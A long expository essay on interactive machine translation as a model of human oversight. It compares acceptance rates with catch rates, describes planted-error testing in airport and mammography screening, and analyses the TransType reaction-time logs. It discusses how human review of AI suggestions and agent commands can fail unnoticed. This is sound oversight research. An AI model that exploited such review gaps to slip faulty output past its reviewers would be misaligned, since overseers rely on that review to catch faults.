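# Interactive machine translation as a model of human oversight: what accepting and rejecting suggestions shows

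## How interactive machine translation works, and why it resembles oversight

In interactive machine translation, a program predicts how the translator will finish a sentence and revises the prediction each time the translator types. The translator can accept the prediction, accept part of it and correct the rest, or ignore it and keep typing. George Foster, Pierre Isabelle and Pierre Plamondon set out the idea in 1997 in a Canadian project called TransType, and researchers have built and tested such systems since.

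Code editors, writing tools and AI agents that ask permission before they act now work in much the same way as interactive machine translation. In each, a person decides whether a machine's proposal takes effect. This resembles human oversight, in which someone monitors a system and can correct, stop or override it. Translation is a good place to test whether it really is oversight, because the task is well understood and the software records every keystroke.

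### The prediction loop

The translation on the screen consists of a prefix, which the translator has already approved or corrected, and a suffix, which the system proposes as the continuation. The prefix starts empty, so the first suffix is a translation of the whole sentence. The translator reads until the first error and corrects it, and everything up to and including the correction becomes the new prefix. The system then proposes a new suffix, and this repeats until the translator accepts the sentence.

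Barrachina, Bender and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Approaches to Computer-Assisted Translation*, describe the systems of TransType2, the European project that followed TransType, and give the loop the mathematical form that later work has kept. Write x for the source sentence, p for the prefix and s for a possible suffix. The system proposes

ŝ = argmax over s of P(s | x, p)

which is the suffix with the highest probability, given the source sentence and the text already fixed. The probabilities come from a model trained on existing translations (in TransType2, about 50,000 sentence pairs from Xerox printer manuals, or over 200,000 from the Bulletin of the European Union).

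Because p is fixed during the search, P(s | x, p) equals P(p, s | x) divided by a constant, so the same suffix maximises both. P(p, s | x) is the probability of a complete translation that begins with p, which an ordinary translation model can compute. Only the search has to change, so that it is limited to translations that begin with the translator's text.

Completing a translator's prefix took some engineering in the TransType2 years. Two of the three kinds of system built a graph of likely translations for each sentence and looked for the best path starting with the prefix. If no path contained what the translator had typed, the program used the path closest to it in spelling. Neural models suit the task better because they produce a sentence one word at a time, from left to right. Wuebker, Green and colleagues (2016), in *Models and Inference for Prefix-Constrained Machine Translation*,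 fed the prefix through the network word by word and then searched for the rest without constraint.

### A worked example

Suppose a translator is translating "Turn off the printer before you open the cover" into Spanish and has in mind *Apague la impresora antes de abrir la tapa.* The sentence and the suggestions are made up, but the procedure is standard for systems that react to every keystroke.

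| Corrections so far | Prefix | Suffix the system proposes | What the translator does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (empty) | Desconecte la impresora antes de abrir la cubierta. | types "A" |
| 1 | A | pague la impresora antes de que abra la cubierta. | moves to after "antes de", types "a" |
| 2 | Apague la impresora antes de a | brir la cubierta. | moves to after "abrir la", types "t" |
| 3 | Apague la impresora antes de abrir la t | apa. | accepts |

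Typing the sentence unaided takes 43 keystrokes, counting spaces and the full stop. With the system it takes three, plus two cursor movements and one action to accept. *Statistical phrase-based models for interactive computer-assisted translation* (Tomás and Casacuberta, 2006) includes a real session in which translating a Spanish sentence as "Move scanned documents to another folder", which is 40 characters long, also took three keystrokes.

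The translator makes three corrections to the printer sentence, each for a different reason. *Desconecte* is a mistake because it means "disconnect", and the manual's instruction is only to switch the printer off. *Cubierta* is a good word for a cover, but this translator prefers *tapa*. The middle correction fixes a problem that the loop itself introduced. The first suggestion correctly had *antes de abrir*, but the second replaced it with the clumsier *antes de que abra*.

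*Interactive-Predictive Translation based on Multiple Word-Segments* (Domingo, Peris and Casacuberta, 2016) describes this last problem as a known weakness of working from left to right, since nothing protects correct words beyond the cursor. It instead lets the translator mark every correct stretch, wherever it is in the sentence, and the system keeps them all. In simulated tests, this reduced the share of words that needed correcting by up to 29 percentage points but required more clicking.

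The usual alternative to the loop is post-editing, in which the translator corrects a complete machine translation. The translation does not change in response to the edits, so correcting the beginning of a sentence cannot improve or spoil the end. Post-editing the first suggestion above would have meant replacing two words instead of three, but typing ten letters instead of three and deleting the old words.

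The two methods also differ in what happens to text that nobody reads. A mistake in a post-edited draft stays there unless someone notices it. In the original TransType design, a suggestion that the translator ignored never entered the translation. Systems that propose the rest of the sentence fall in between, because the translator can accept all of it with a single action.

### Counting effort

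Researchers compare these systems with a handful of ratios, all of which the printer sentence can illustrate:

- The keystroke ratio is the number of keystrokes divided by the number of characters in the finished translation: 3/43, or 7%.
- The word stroke ratio is the number of words the translator has to correct divided by the number of words in the finished translation: 3/8, or 37.5%.
- The mouse-action ratio is the number of cursor movements, plus one per sentence for the final acceptance, divided by the number of characters: again 3/43.
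- The keystroke and mouse-action ratio adds the first and the third together, which gives 14%.

The measured benefit depends heavily on whether characters or words are counted. When Tomás and Casacuberta compared the loop with post-editing on Spanish manuals translated into English, the share of characters that needed changing fell from 24.7% to 9.3%, but the share of words fell only from 34.9% to 30.0%. From French into English, the share of words rose slightly, from 58.0% to 61.6%. They also found that faster suggestions were less accurate. Allowing the program 13 seconds per suggestion instead of a hundredth of a second lowered the keystroke ratio from 11.2% to 8.3%, but no translator would wait that long, and they settled on about 80 milliseconds.

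Barrachina and colleagues report that the loop can save up to 80% of the typing. Their best system for English into Spanish had a combined keystroke and mouse-action ratio of 16.7% on the printer manuals and 27.8% on the EU bulletins. With a poor model, the loop can add work. Domingo and Casacuberta (2019), in *An Interactive Machine Translation Framework for Modernizing Historical Documents*, tested it on a fourteenth-century Spanish book for which they had no suitable training text. Their simulated scholar had to correct at least 95% of the words with the system's help, compared with 86% when starting from the unmodified old text.

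None of these ratios measures reading. In *Improving Interactive Machine Translation via Mouse Actions*, Sanchis-Trilles, Ortiz-Martínez and colleagues (2008) call the keystroke ratio optimistic because every keystroke brings a new suggestion, but the score doesn't include the time it takes to read them all. They preferred the word stroke ratio because they assumed that each word stroke includes the effort of reading one new suffix. They thought their own results were pessimistic in another respect, because a test with a single reference translation counts *cubierta* as an error whenever the reference has its synonym *tapa*.

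Domingo and colleagues go further and treat the mouse-action ratio as a measure of the mental effort of supervision. A count of clicks is a weak measure of that effort, because a translator who weighs every word against the source and then clicks once gets the same score as one who clicks after a glance.

### What the method takes for granted

The system infers approval from where the translator places the cursor or makes a correction, without requiring the translator to confirm each word. In the scheme of Sanchis-Trilles and colleagues, placing the cursor in a suggestion counts as validating everything to its left and rejecting the next word. The system then immediately searches for the most probable suffix that starts with a different word, before the translator types anything. If the new suffix is no better, the translator can click again to reject it too. Domingo and Casacuberta likewise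 write that correcting a word "inherently" validates all the words before it. The text approved in this way is called the validated prefix.

The inference is sound if the translator has read the words in question. Suppose the translator of the printer sentence skims past *Desconecte* and stops only at *cubierta*. The system then treats *Desconecte la impresora antes de abrir la* as approved and fits every later suggestion to it. The log records seven accepted words and a correction, just as it would if the translator had considered *Desconecte* and decided to keep it.

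Laboratory tests cannot reveal this problem, because the "user" in them is another program. Barrachina and colleagues had it compare each suggestion with a reference translation, find the first character that differed, type the correct one, and repeat until the two matched. They acknowledge that translation quality is not in question, because the simulated human "ensures 'perfect' translation results". Simulating the user was reasonable for measuring how much typing a system could save, since a simulated user is cheap and treats every system alike. But it also fixes the catch rate, the share of faulty suggestions that the human rejects or corrects, at 100%.

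Later simulations are more lifelike in some ways, but their simulated users still never overlook an error. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *IMTLab*, built a platform for comparing interactive systems in which simulated users can lose patience, for example when the system fails to respect a correction or the exchange takes too many rounds. An impatient user stops interacting and post-edits the sentence until it matches the reference. The simulated user in *Segment-Based Interactive Machine Translation for Pre-trained Models* (2024) always validates every stretch of text that agrees with the reference, then corrects the leftmost wrong word. Evidence about checking therefore has to come from trials with professional translators, which began long before these simulations, in the TransType projects.

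### From TransType to chatbots

In earlier interactive systems, the user answered questions about the source text, such as which of two meanings a word had. Foster, Isabelle and Plamondon moved the interaction to the translation itself. TransType could complete only a word or a short set phrase, while TransType2 could complete the rest of the sentence. The European project CASMACAT and the company Lilt built further systems that worked from left to right.

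Wuebker and colleagues at Lilt and Stanford refined the older phrase-based technique, which raised the share of next words it predicted correctly from 28.5% to 41.2% on English news translated into German. A neural network reached 53.0%, but at the time it ran about a hundred times more slowly.

Other systems let the translator work out of order. *TranSmart* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a Tencent system, open to the public since 2018, in which the translator can supply the difficult words first, anywhere in the sentence, and the program fills in the rest. But in the IMTLab comparison, which used both simulated and real users, keeping to a fixed prefix still required the least editing effort. ChatGPT also did well on editing effort, but was less reliable at preserving corrections scattered through a sentence.

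The professionals interviewed in two 2026 papers mostly use tools other than prefix-style ones. For *CHORUS*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed six translators, each with at least six years' experience. All six named a general-purpose chatbot as their main day-to-day AI aid, and kept dedicated translation software for projects that came with a translation memory, a store of earlier translations for reuse. In *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026), the nine interviewees who had tried language models for translation used them mostly to look things up. These groups are too small to show how common prefix-style tools remain.

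They do give some idea of what a chat window lacks. One of the six complained that the chatbot "often rewrites everything at once", which made it impossible to tell whether it had fixed the terminology or only changed the style, so the whole passage had to be rechecked. Another wanted a way to tell the chatbot that a passage had been through three revisions and should stay as it was. The prefix method keeps everything to the left of the cursor unchanged without the translator having to ask.

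Wang and colleagues responded with a system that splits the rewrite into separate suggestions on accuracy, terminology, fluency and four other aspects of quality. Thirty licensed English–Chinese translators finished their work 33.8% faster with it than with a GPT-5.3 chat window, and their translations scored better on automatic quality measures.

### The case for the analogy

If people can oversee a machine by accepting and rejecting its suggestions, they ought to be able to do it in translation. The translator is an expert who could do the whole job alone, unlike many people who approve the output of AI systems. Translators can check each suggestion against the source sentence, and each decision concerns a sentence at most, often only a few words. Professional translators also answer to their clients for the result, which gives them a reason to care about it.

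A translator's correction also goes straight into p, and the next suggestion has to begin with p. In most other kinds of review, a person who finds a fault writes a comment or files a report, which may not change anything. This guarantee depends on the system's design, and some newer systems relax it. TranSmart, for example, has a mode that treats the translator's words as soft constraints, so its output may leave some of them out. The translator can also go back and change anything before delivery, whereas a command approved for an AI agent may delete files before anyone can reverse the decision.

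These conditions help people resist automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, but they don't guarantee that anyone will. The formal model assumes that the translator already has a translation in mind and compares each suggestion with it. The simulated user does this with the reference translation. A real translator may still be deciding when the suggestion appears, and may come to want *Desconecte* because it was the first word on the screen, in which case there is no mismatch to notice.

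The effort measures would not show the difference, and if anything they would give a better score to the less careful translator. Someone who accepted the first suggestion for the printer sentence without reading it would have a keystroke ratio of zero, the best possible score, even though the manual would then contain a mistaken instruction to disconnect the printer.

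## What an acceptance rate can and cannot show about checking

A log of accepted and rejected suggestions gives the acceptance rate, which is the share of displayed suggestions that the human accepts. The catch rate, the share of faulty suggestions that the human rejects, is more useful for judging oversight, but it cannot be calculated from the log because nobody has marked which suggestions were faulty.

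### One acceptance rate, very different reviewers

Three quantities determine the acceptance rate A. Let e be the share of suggestions that are faulty, f the share of good suggestions that the human refuses, and m the share of faulty suggestions that the human accepts. Then

A = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e·m

The acceptance rate is A = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e·m, where e is the share of suggestions that are faulty, f is the share of good suggestions that the human rejects, and m is the share of faulty suggestions that the human accepts. The first term is the share of all suggestions that are good and accepted, and the second is the share that are faulty and accepted. The catch rate, which is the share of faulty suggestions that the human rejects, is 1 − m. A log records only A, which is not enough to determine e, f and m.

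Suppose that 3% of suggestions are faulty and the human accepts 97%. That looks ideal, and a perfect checker would indeed produce it. So would several other people, as the figures for 10,000 suggestions (300 of them faulty) show:

| Reviewer | Good suggestions refused | Faulty suggestions accepted | Acceptance rate | Catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect checker | 0 | 0 | 97% | 100% |
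| Lenient reviewer | 240 | 240 | 97% | 20% |
| Reviewer who rejects 3% at random | 291 | 291 | 97% | 3% |

The lenient reviewer accepts 80% of the faulty suggestions and rejects about 2.5% of the good ones. These mistakes cancel out in the total, so the acceptance rate is the same as a perfect reviewer's even though 240 faulty suggestions get through.

Translators normally refuse some good suggestions. The translator who wanted *tapa* instead of *cubierta* refused a correct word, and in translation such differences of taste can easily outnumber real faults. If e is 3%, catching every fault instead of none lowers the acceptance rate by only three percentage points, and a small difference in how fussy translators are could hide that.

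Changes in the acceptance rate over time are no easier to interpret. Suppose a reviewer rejects 2% of good suggestions and accepts 20% of faulty ones, and 10% of the system's suggestions are faulty. The acceptance rate is 90.2%. If it later rises to 95.7%, the system may have improved until only 3% of its suggestions are faulty. Or the system may be unchanged, and the reviewer may now accept about 75% of faulty suggestions instead of 20%.

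The acceptance rate, A, is more informative if someone has separately measured e, the share of suggestions that are faulty. A person cannot catch more faulty suggestions than they reject in total, so the catch rate is at most (1 − A)/e. If 3% of suggestions are faulty and the person accepts 99.5%, they caught at most 17% of the faults. A very high acceptance rate can therefore prove that the person missed most of the faults. It is much harder to prove that checking worked. With e at 3%, the acceptance rate would have to be below 3% to guarantee that the person caught any faults.

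### Reading and detecting

To catch a fault, a person has to read the suggestion, recognise what is wrong with it and reject it. Someone who reads every suggestion but recognises only one fault in five catches 20% of the faults, and so does someone who reads only a fifth of the faulty suggestions but recognises the fault in each. More time or fewer suggestions would help the person who reads too little, but probably not the person who reads everything and misses most of the faults.

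Eye tracking can separate failing to look at a target from looking at it and still missing it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 32 students look for a T or an O among 24 similar shapes, with each target present in about a tenth of the displays. Under ordinary conditions, the students missed 32% of the targets. In about 18% of the displays with a target, their eyes never landed on it, which leaves about 14% in which they looked at the target and still answered that there was none.

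Experts also miss some things because they don't look and others despite looking. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that 24% to 36% of the lesions missed in mammograms were in areas the radiologist had not searched. The rest were in areas the radiologist had searched, so proof that a reviewer had looked at everything would still not rule out many misses.

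A person can also look at a correct suggestion and wrongly reject it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the second readers missed 45 cancers in 1,760 readings. An AI system acting as first reader had correctly flagged 13 of the 45, but the second readers dismissed those flags. An acceptance log would record these as 13 rejections, which people usually take as a sign that someone is checking.

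### What happens to suggestions nobody reads

The catch rate also depends on the unread default, which is what happens to a suggestion the human doesn't read. If unread suggestions stay, the catch rate is r·d, because every unread fault gets through. If they disappear, the catch rate is r·d + (1 − r), because every unread fault is removed, along with the unread suggestions that were correct.

Someone might read a random half of the suggestions and judge those perfectly. Again, 3% of all suggestions are faulty. Where unread suggestions disappear, as in the original TransType, this person accepts 48.5% of all suggestions and no faults get through. Where unread text stays, as in a draft for post-editing, the same person in effect accepts 98.5%, and half the faults survive. If they read only a quarter of the suggestions, the acceptance rate falls to about 24% where unread text disappears and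 rises to about 99% where it stays.

Inattention can thus raise or lower the acceptance rate, so comparing the rates of two products means little without knowing their defaults. A low rate is not evidence of scrutiny either. Where suggestions disappear by default, a person can reach a catch rate of 100% through blind rejection, dismissing every suggestion too quickly to have read it. This keeps the faults out, but it also rejects the good suggestions, and the person has judged neither.

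### Other evidence that would help

Reaction times limit how much of a suggestion a person could have read before deciding. Nobody reads a ten-word suggestion in a fifth of a second, so a decision that fast must rest on something else. The TransType trials recorded times of this kind. A slow decision doesn't show that the person read the suggestion, since they may have been thinking about the source text or answering the phone. Gaze recordings come closer to measuring r, but a person can look at a sentence without taking it in, and the recordings provide little information about d.

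Later edits show deferred verification, in which a person accepts a suggestion first and checks it afterwards, if at all. A translator who accepts a wrong word and fixes it a minute later has caught the error, but the log still records an acceptance. However, edits reveal only the errors that someone noticed, and some edits reflect a change of mind about style rather than a correction.

A second person can estimate the catch rate by independently reviewing random samples of both the accepted and the rejected suggestions. In the lenient reviewer's log, a sample of 500 accepted suggestions would contain about 12 faults, and a sample of 100 rejected ones about 20. Scaling both up to the full log gives roughly 240 faults accepted and 60 rejected, for a catch rate of 20%.

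A second review gives an accurate catch rate only if the second person finds what the first one missed. In the AI mammography study, the second reader missed 45 cancers, and the first reader also missed 32 of them. If both reviewers overlook the same difficult faults, those faults are left out of the calculation and the catch rate comes out too high.

### Planting errors

A planted error is a fault that someone inserts on purpose to measure how often the human notices. Researchers and regulators have used the method in mammography and baggage screening, and more recently with the commands that coding agents ask permission to run. If the human catches k of n planted errors, the estimated catch rate is p = k/n, which can be calculated without knowing e or f.

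With a small n, chance matters a great deal. A standard 95% confidence interval, known as the Wilson interval, runs between the two values of

( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96. Suppose the lenient reviewer gets 20 planted errors and catches four. The interval runs from 8% to 42%. That is wide, but it is enough to rule out a perfect checker, which 10,000 entries in the acceptance log could not do. Narrowing it to about five points either side of 20% would take around 250 planted errors. When a reviewer catches all of them, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²), so a perfect score on 20 still allows for a true catch rate of 84%.

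The interval accounts only for chance. It relies on the assumption that the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones, and this assumption has caused considerable problems at airports.

### Airport screening

Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts prerecorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of passengers' bags while screeners are at work. A screener who spots one sees a message that the threat was fictional. The system records the hit rate, which is a catch rate for planted errors. At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

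Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. They then had 51 of its screeners judge 600 of the projected images. The screeners rated 34% as unrealistic, either because the object sat at an impossible place or angle or because no terrorist would have hidden it that way, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Such problems affected 65% of the images with the threat projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% of those with the threat inside a bag.

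Unrealistic threats should generally be easier to find, so Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how well screeners detect real threats. They still consider it useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on projected threats also do better in certification tests. The likely overstatement is a serious limitation when estimating how many real faults get through, because that estimate depends on the absolute hit rate.

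An organisation can run such tests for years without learning much from them, as happened in the US. *Aviation Security*, an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that airports sent incomplete projection results to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because the software could not upload them automatically. The TSA did not analyse the national data it had received until 2017, when it decided that projection was good for keeping screeners alert but too random to guide their training.

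The TSA also ran covert tests in which role players carried prohibited items through checkpoints. These look more realistic than projected images, but they too seem to have overstated how well screeners performed. In *Aviation Security*, testimony to the US Senate, Grover (2016) reported that an independent contractor's tests suggested the results of one of the programmes were inflated.

Undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security got weapons or explosives through 95% of the time in their own tests, according to an ABC News report that Good Morning America later recalled. That figure covers the whole checkpoint, including pat-downs, so it can't be compared with the 88% for X-ray images in Europe. But the undercover testers were trying to get through, as a real attacker would, whereas the pictures of guns were placed at random.

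### Why rare faults are easier to miss

One reason for projecting threats is that real ones almost never appear, and people are worse at finding things they rarely see. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 by varying how often a target appeared in images loosely resembling those that baggage screeners view.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 young adults looking for tools among toys, clothes and other objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, studied the question in a hospital. Over nine months they inserted 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists. Six of the radiologists later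 read all 100 in a laboratory session.

| Experiment | Share of images with a target | Share of targets missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wolfe and colleagues, 2005 | 50%, 1% | 7%, 30% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections allowed | 50%, 10%, 2% | 10%, 19%, 31% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 50%, 10%, 2% | 4%, 10%, 10% |
| Evans and colleagues, laboratory and clinic | 50%, about 1% | 12%, 30% |

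Being able to correct an answer made a large difference. Before making corrections, the people with the extra key had missed 27% of the rarest tools, much like everyone else. Many had evidently seen the tool just after pressing "absent" out of habit. This suggests that an undo button could help people fix some faults they accept too quickly, as long as they notice within a moment or two.

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that radiologists would have the same problem, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and have time to think. The hospital experiment suggests that they do have it. In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 planted cancers, a catch rate of 70% (confidence interval 56% to 81%). Each of the 15 was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers, and seven were found by all six. The comparison is imperfect because the laboratory readers knew they were in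 an experiment and were not diagnosing real patients. The researchers point out that, if anything, this should have made the readers less careful.

The novices and experts in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* did not miss rare lesions more often, which may be because the task was fairly easy, but the overall evidence for the effect is strong. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had no reliable effect on people's ability to tell targets from other things (sensitivity), but it made them demand much more evidence before reporting a target (the criterion). Small studies reported the largest shifts in criterion, so the true shift may be smaller than the average.

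A person who gets used to good suggestions will tend to refuse fewer good ones and accept more faulty ones. This lowers f and raises m in the acceptance formula, and both changes raise the acceptance rate. The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every answer whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. A reviewer may draw the same conclusion from a long run of approvals with no bad consequences.

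A more reliable system is still safer overall. If a person reviewed 10,000 suggestions with the miss rates from 2005, 350 faults would get through when half the suggestions were faulty, and 30 when 1% were. But the number getting through would fall only about twelvefold, while the total number of faults would fall fiftyfold. Anyone who measured the catch rate with the older system and assumed it still held would expect seven faults to get through instead of 30.

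Particular kinds of fault can be far rarer than faults in general. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analyzed millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a game about screening bags. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. All of these experiments used pictures. We don't know whether the numbers carry over to sentences or computer code, though a shift in how much evidence people demand doesn't seem specific to pictures.

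### Whether testing changes the behaviour it measures

People who expect tests pay more attention, so planted errors measure something other than ordinary work. Becker and colleagues found that adding extra targets to a search task, with feedback after each, made people better at finding the real targets. In the eye-tracking experiment, detection rose from 68% to about 76%. A further experiment suggested that the improvement came more from the impression that targets were common than from the feedback.

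The extra alertness caused by planted errors matters less if the planting continues after the measurement. When an airport plants threats every day, its screeners are also more alert when they inspect real bags, so the measurement describes normal conditions. If a company plants errors for one week and then stops, the result will probably overstate how well its staff check during the rest of the year.

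Even if the tests never stop, they may improve checking only for the kinds of error they contain. When Becker and colleagues planted only one of two possible targets, people got better at finding that one and no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggests this was because they looked first at shapes resembling the target that appeared most often in the tests, and did not inspect more of the display. If a translation agency planted only wrong numbers, its translators might therefore check numbers very carefully and score higher on the tests, but miss as many mistranslated negations as before.

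Planted errors should therefore be varied, and rare enough that they don't make faults seem common. Evans and colleagues kept their planted cases suitably rare. These raised the share of mammograms showing cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising one. The radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, so people can know that they are being tested, as long as they can't tell which cases are tests.

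The evidence that planting errors improves checking is weaker than the evidence that it measures checking. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve the detection of rare targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that these bursts also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram.

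### The case for using ordinary records

Planting faults is intrusive, so there is a reasonable case for verifying oversight from records a system already keeps. An auditor would look at how often people reject or correct the system's output and then review individual cases. Several governance proposals from 2026 would supply these records. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes a gate that AI actions must pass before they take effect, along with audit trails and a named human who authorises recovery after a stop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls for an auditable chain that connects source data to each decision, action and effect. Neither proposal includes a measured catch rate, and Ahn states that nobody has yet built or tested the protocol.

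Ordinary records contain the faults that the system makes, whereas planted errors include only those somebody thought of. Collecting these records doesn't change anyone's behaviour much or waste reviewers' time. A sudden change in the rejection rate can help an auditor decide where to look, and a rate far below the known share of faults is enough to show that reviewers are accepting many of them.

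But the audit's value depends mostly on the case review. If auditors draw cases at random from the accepted suggestions as well as the rejected ones, they are doing the independent re-review described above, and they can estimate the catch rate. If they look only at rejections, corrections and complaints, they will miss the faults that nobody noticed. Auditing the lenient reviewer this way would turn up 60 good catches and some fussiness about style, but none of the 240 accepted faults.

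If one accepted suggestion in 10,000 is faulty, auditors reviewing at random would have to read about 100,000 to find ten, and they would be prone to miss faults because they are so rare. Planting a few dozen errors would require much less reading, though the errors take care to prepare. Evans and colleagues had to invent names and medical histories for their planted patients and keep the cases out of the official records. A planted command for an AI agent needs a similar safeguard so that it does not run if the person approves it.

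## The TransType trials: reaction times and unread suggestions

The TransType trials had no planted errors, but their logs record when each suggestion appeared and when the translator next acted. Those times indicate that translators rejected many suggestions without looking at them.

### The Montreal prototype

The prototype was a text editor from the Université de Montréal for translating English into French. After every character the translator typed, a menu at the cursor showed the seven most probable continuations, mostly single words. The translator could accept one with a key or the mouse, or keep typing, which rejected them all.

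*User Interface Aspects of a Translation Typing System* (Sauvé, Langlais and Lapalme, 2001) describes a trial in 2000 in which ten translators worked for six minutes without suggestions and then for 25 minutes with them. All ten produced less text per minute with the suggestions, and average output fell by 35%. The drop shrank to 10% when the researchers left out pauses of more than five seconds and counted only the better half of each translator's time with the tool, but choosing the better half biases the result in the tool's favour.

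Some of the trouble came from the design, because many translators pressed Enter to accept a completion and were taken to the next sentence instead. In *Translators at work with TRANSTYPE*, Langlais, Loranger and Lapalme report on a second trial in 2001. They had fixed this problem and begun timing every action to the millisecond. Nine translators worked on isolated sentences from Canadian parliamentary debates. The menu stayed off for the first five to eight minutes to provide a baseline, then came on for 15 to 20 minutes.

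| Translator | Text typed by hand, with suggestions on | Characters per minute, suggestions off | Characters per minute, suggestions on | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 153 | 112 | −27% |
| 2 | 66% | 28 | 53 | +88% |
| 3 | 68% | 114 | 94 | −17% |
| 4 | 88% | 86 | 84 | −3% |
| 5 | 64% | 79 | 48 | −39% |
| 6 | 62% | 113 | 104 | −7% |
| 7 | 59% | 53 | 37 | −30% |
| 8 | 64% | 64 | 40 | −38% |
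| 9 | 87% | 145 | 119 | −18% |
| Average | 69% | 93 | 77 | −17% |

The translators saved 31% of their keystrokes on average, and would have saved 68% if they had always taken the best completion offered. Their output still fell by 17%, or by 10% excluding the first ten minutes with the menu.

Using the menu more did not help. Excluding translator 2, the five who typed less than two-thirds of their text by hand slowed down by 28% on average, and the three who typed the most slowed down by 13%. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think translators 4 and 9 were wrong to ignore most of the suggestions.

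### Rejections too fast to be judgements

Translators took an average of 1.47 seconds to accept a completion. In half the cases where they did not accept one, they did something else within 0.3 seconds, a threshold that also appears in code editors. Langlais and colleagues infer that the translators had not stopped to look at these suggestions, or had not seen them.

They compared the 0.3 seconds with the baseline stage, when keystrokes averaged 0.65 seconds apart. That average includes pauses for thought, so it exaggerates how unusual the fast rejections were. Foster, Langlais and Lapalme (2002), in *User-Friendly Text Prediction for Translators*, provide a better comparison from the same trial: stretches of rapid typing with no suggestions on the screen, which averaged 0.304 seconds per keystroke. So half of the rejections were about as quick as ordinary fast typing, which leaves no extra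 time for reading a menu.

Langlais and colleagues also print part of a log in which a translator types *Santé canada*, the French name of Health Canada. After the translator typed the *S*, the menu listed the rest of the name in sixth place. An eighth of a second later, the translator typed the *a*, and the rest of the name moved to the top of the menu, where it stayed for the next four keystrokes. The translator kept typing, with every pause shorter than 0.2 seconds, and so rejected the correct completion five times in 0.8 seconds.

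The translator probably made no decision about the completion. But the name stayed on the menu long enough that they may have noticed it partway through and decided that typing the rest was easier. A gap of less than 0.3 seconds is therefore strong evidence that the translator didn't read a new suggestion, but weaker evidence that they didn't read one that had been on the menu for several keystrokes.

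Fast rejections greatly lower the acceptance rate. Suppose a translator sees 1,000 menus, accepts something from 50 of them and types past the other 950, half of them within 0.3 seconds. The acceptance rate is 5%, which makes the translator look strict. Without the fast rejections, it is 9.5%, and the translator may have made some of the remaining rejections without reading the menu as well.

Rejecting suggestions unread did not harm the translations, because an ignored menu disappeared along with any errors on it. Ignoring the menu was also often sensible, because accepting a suggestion took about 1.4 seconds, enough time to type two characters, so a completion of one or two letters could not save time. Half of the completions on the menus had fewer than four letters, as did 42% of those the translators accepted. Langlais and colleagues concluded that the program should not display such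 short completions.

### What the translators believed

Almost all of the translators in the 2000 trial thought TransType had made them more productive, though all ten had slowed down. They may have felt faster because each line of text took much less physical work. They produced 1.3 characters per keystroke or click with suggestions on, compared with 0.7 without.

The 2001 group was more sceptical. When asked whether the tool made them faster, four translators said no, two said yes, one said maybe and one said not at the beginning. Langlais and colleagues write that none of these users got faster, but their table shows that translator 2 did, by 88%. Only eight answers appear for nine translators, so the missing answer may be translator 2's.

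That improvement is hard to interpret. Translator 2 was by far the slowest, with a baseline speed of 28 characters per minute. That is only two or three sentences in five to eight minutes, so one awkward sentence could have produced the low figure. Translator 2 also used the suggestions about as much as the others, so saved typing can't fully explain the improvement. The menu may have supplied words the translator was struggling to find, as Langlais and colleagues hoped it would for people who hesitate over a term.

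Most of the 2001 group thought the suggestions had made their translations worse, by interrupting their thoughts and tempting them to translate too literally. They did like the completions for numbers and proper names, which are easy to miscopy. The researchers did not grade the translations, and whether the group was right about quality can't be determined from the logs, because a stiff, literal phrase would be logged as a successful suggestion if the translator accepted it.

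In *Tracing Translations in the Making*, Macklovitch, Nguyen and Lapalme (2005) argue for using logs rather than interviews because experts may not be aware of what they do, or may say what the interviewer wants to hear. The translators' beliefs about speed support this argument, but their opinions were the only evidence anyone had collected about quality.

### Predicting whether a suggestion is worth reading

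Foster and colleagues used the 2001 logs to design a predictor that would interrupt less. It replaces the menu with a single completion of up to five words, chosen for its expected benefit to the translator, and shows nothing if no completion is likely to save time. They tested it only on simulated translators.

As before, x is the source sentence, p is the prefix and s is a possible suffix, which may now stop well short of the end of the sentence. Let l be the number of characters in s, and k the number that are correct before the first mistake. The expected benefit, measured in keystrokes, is

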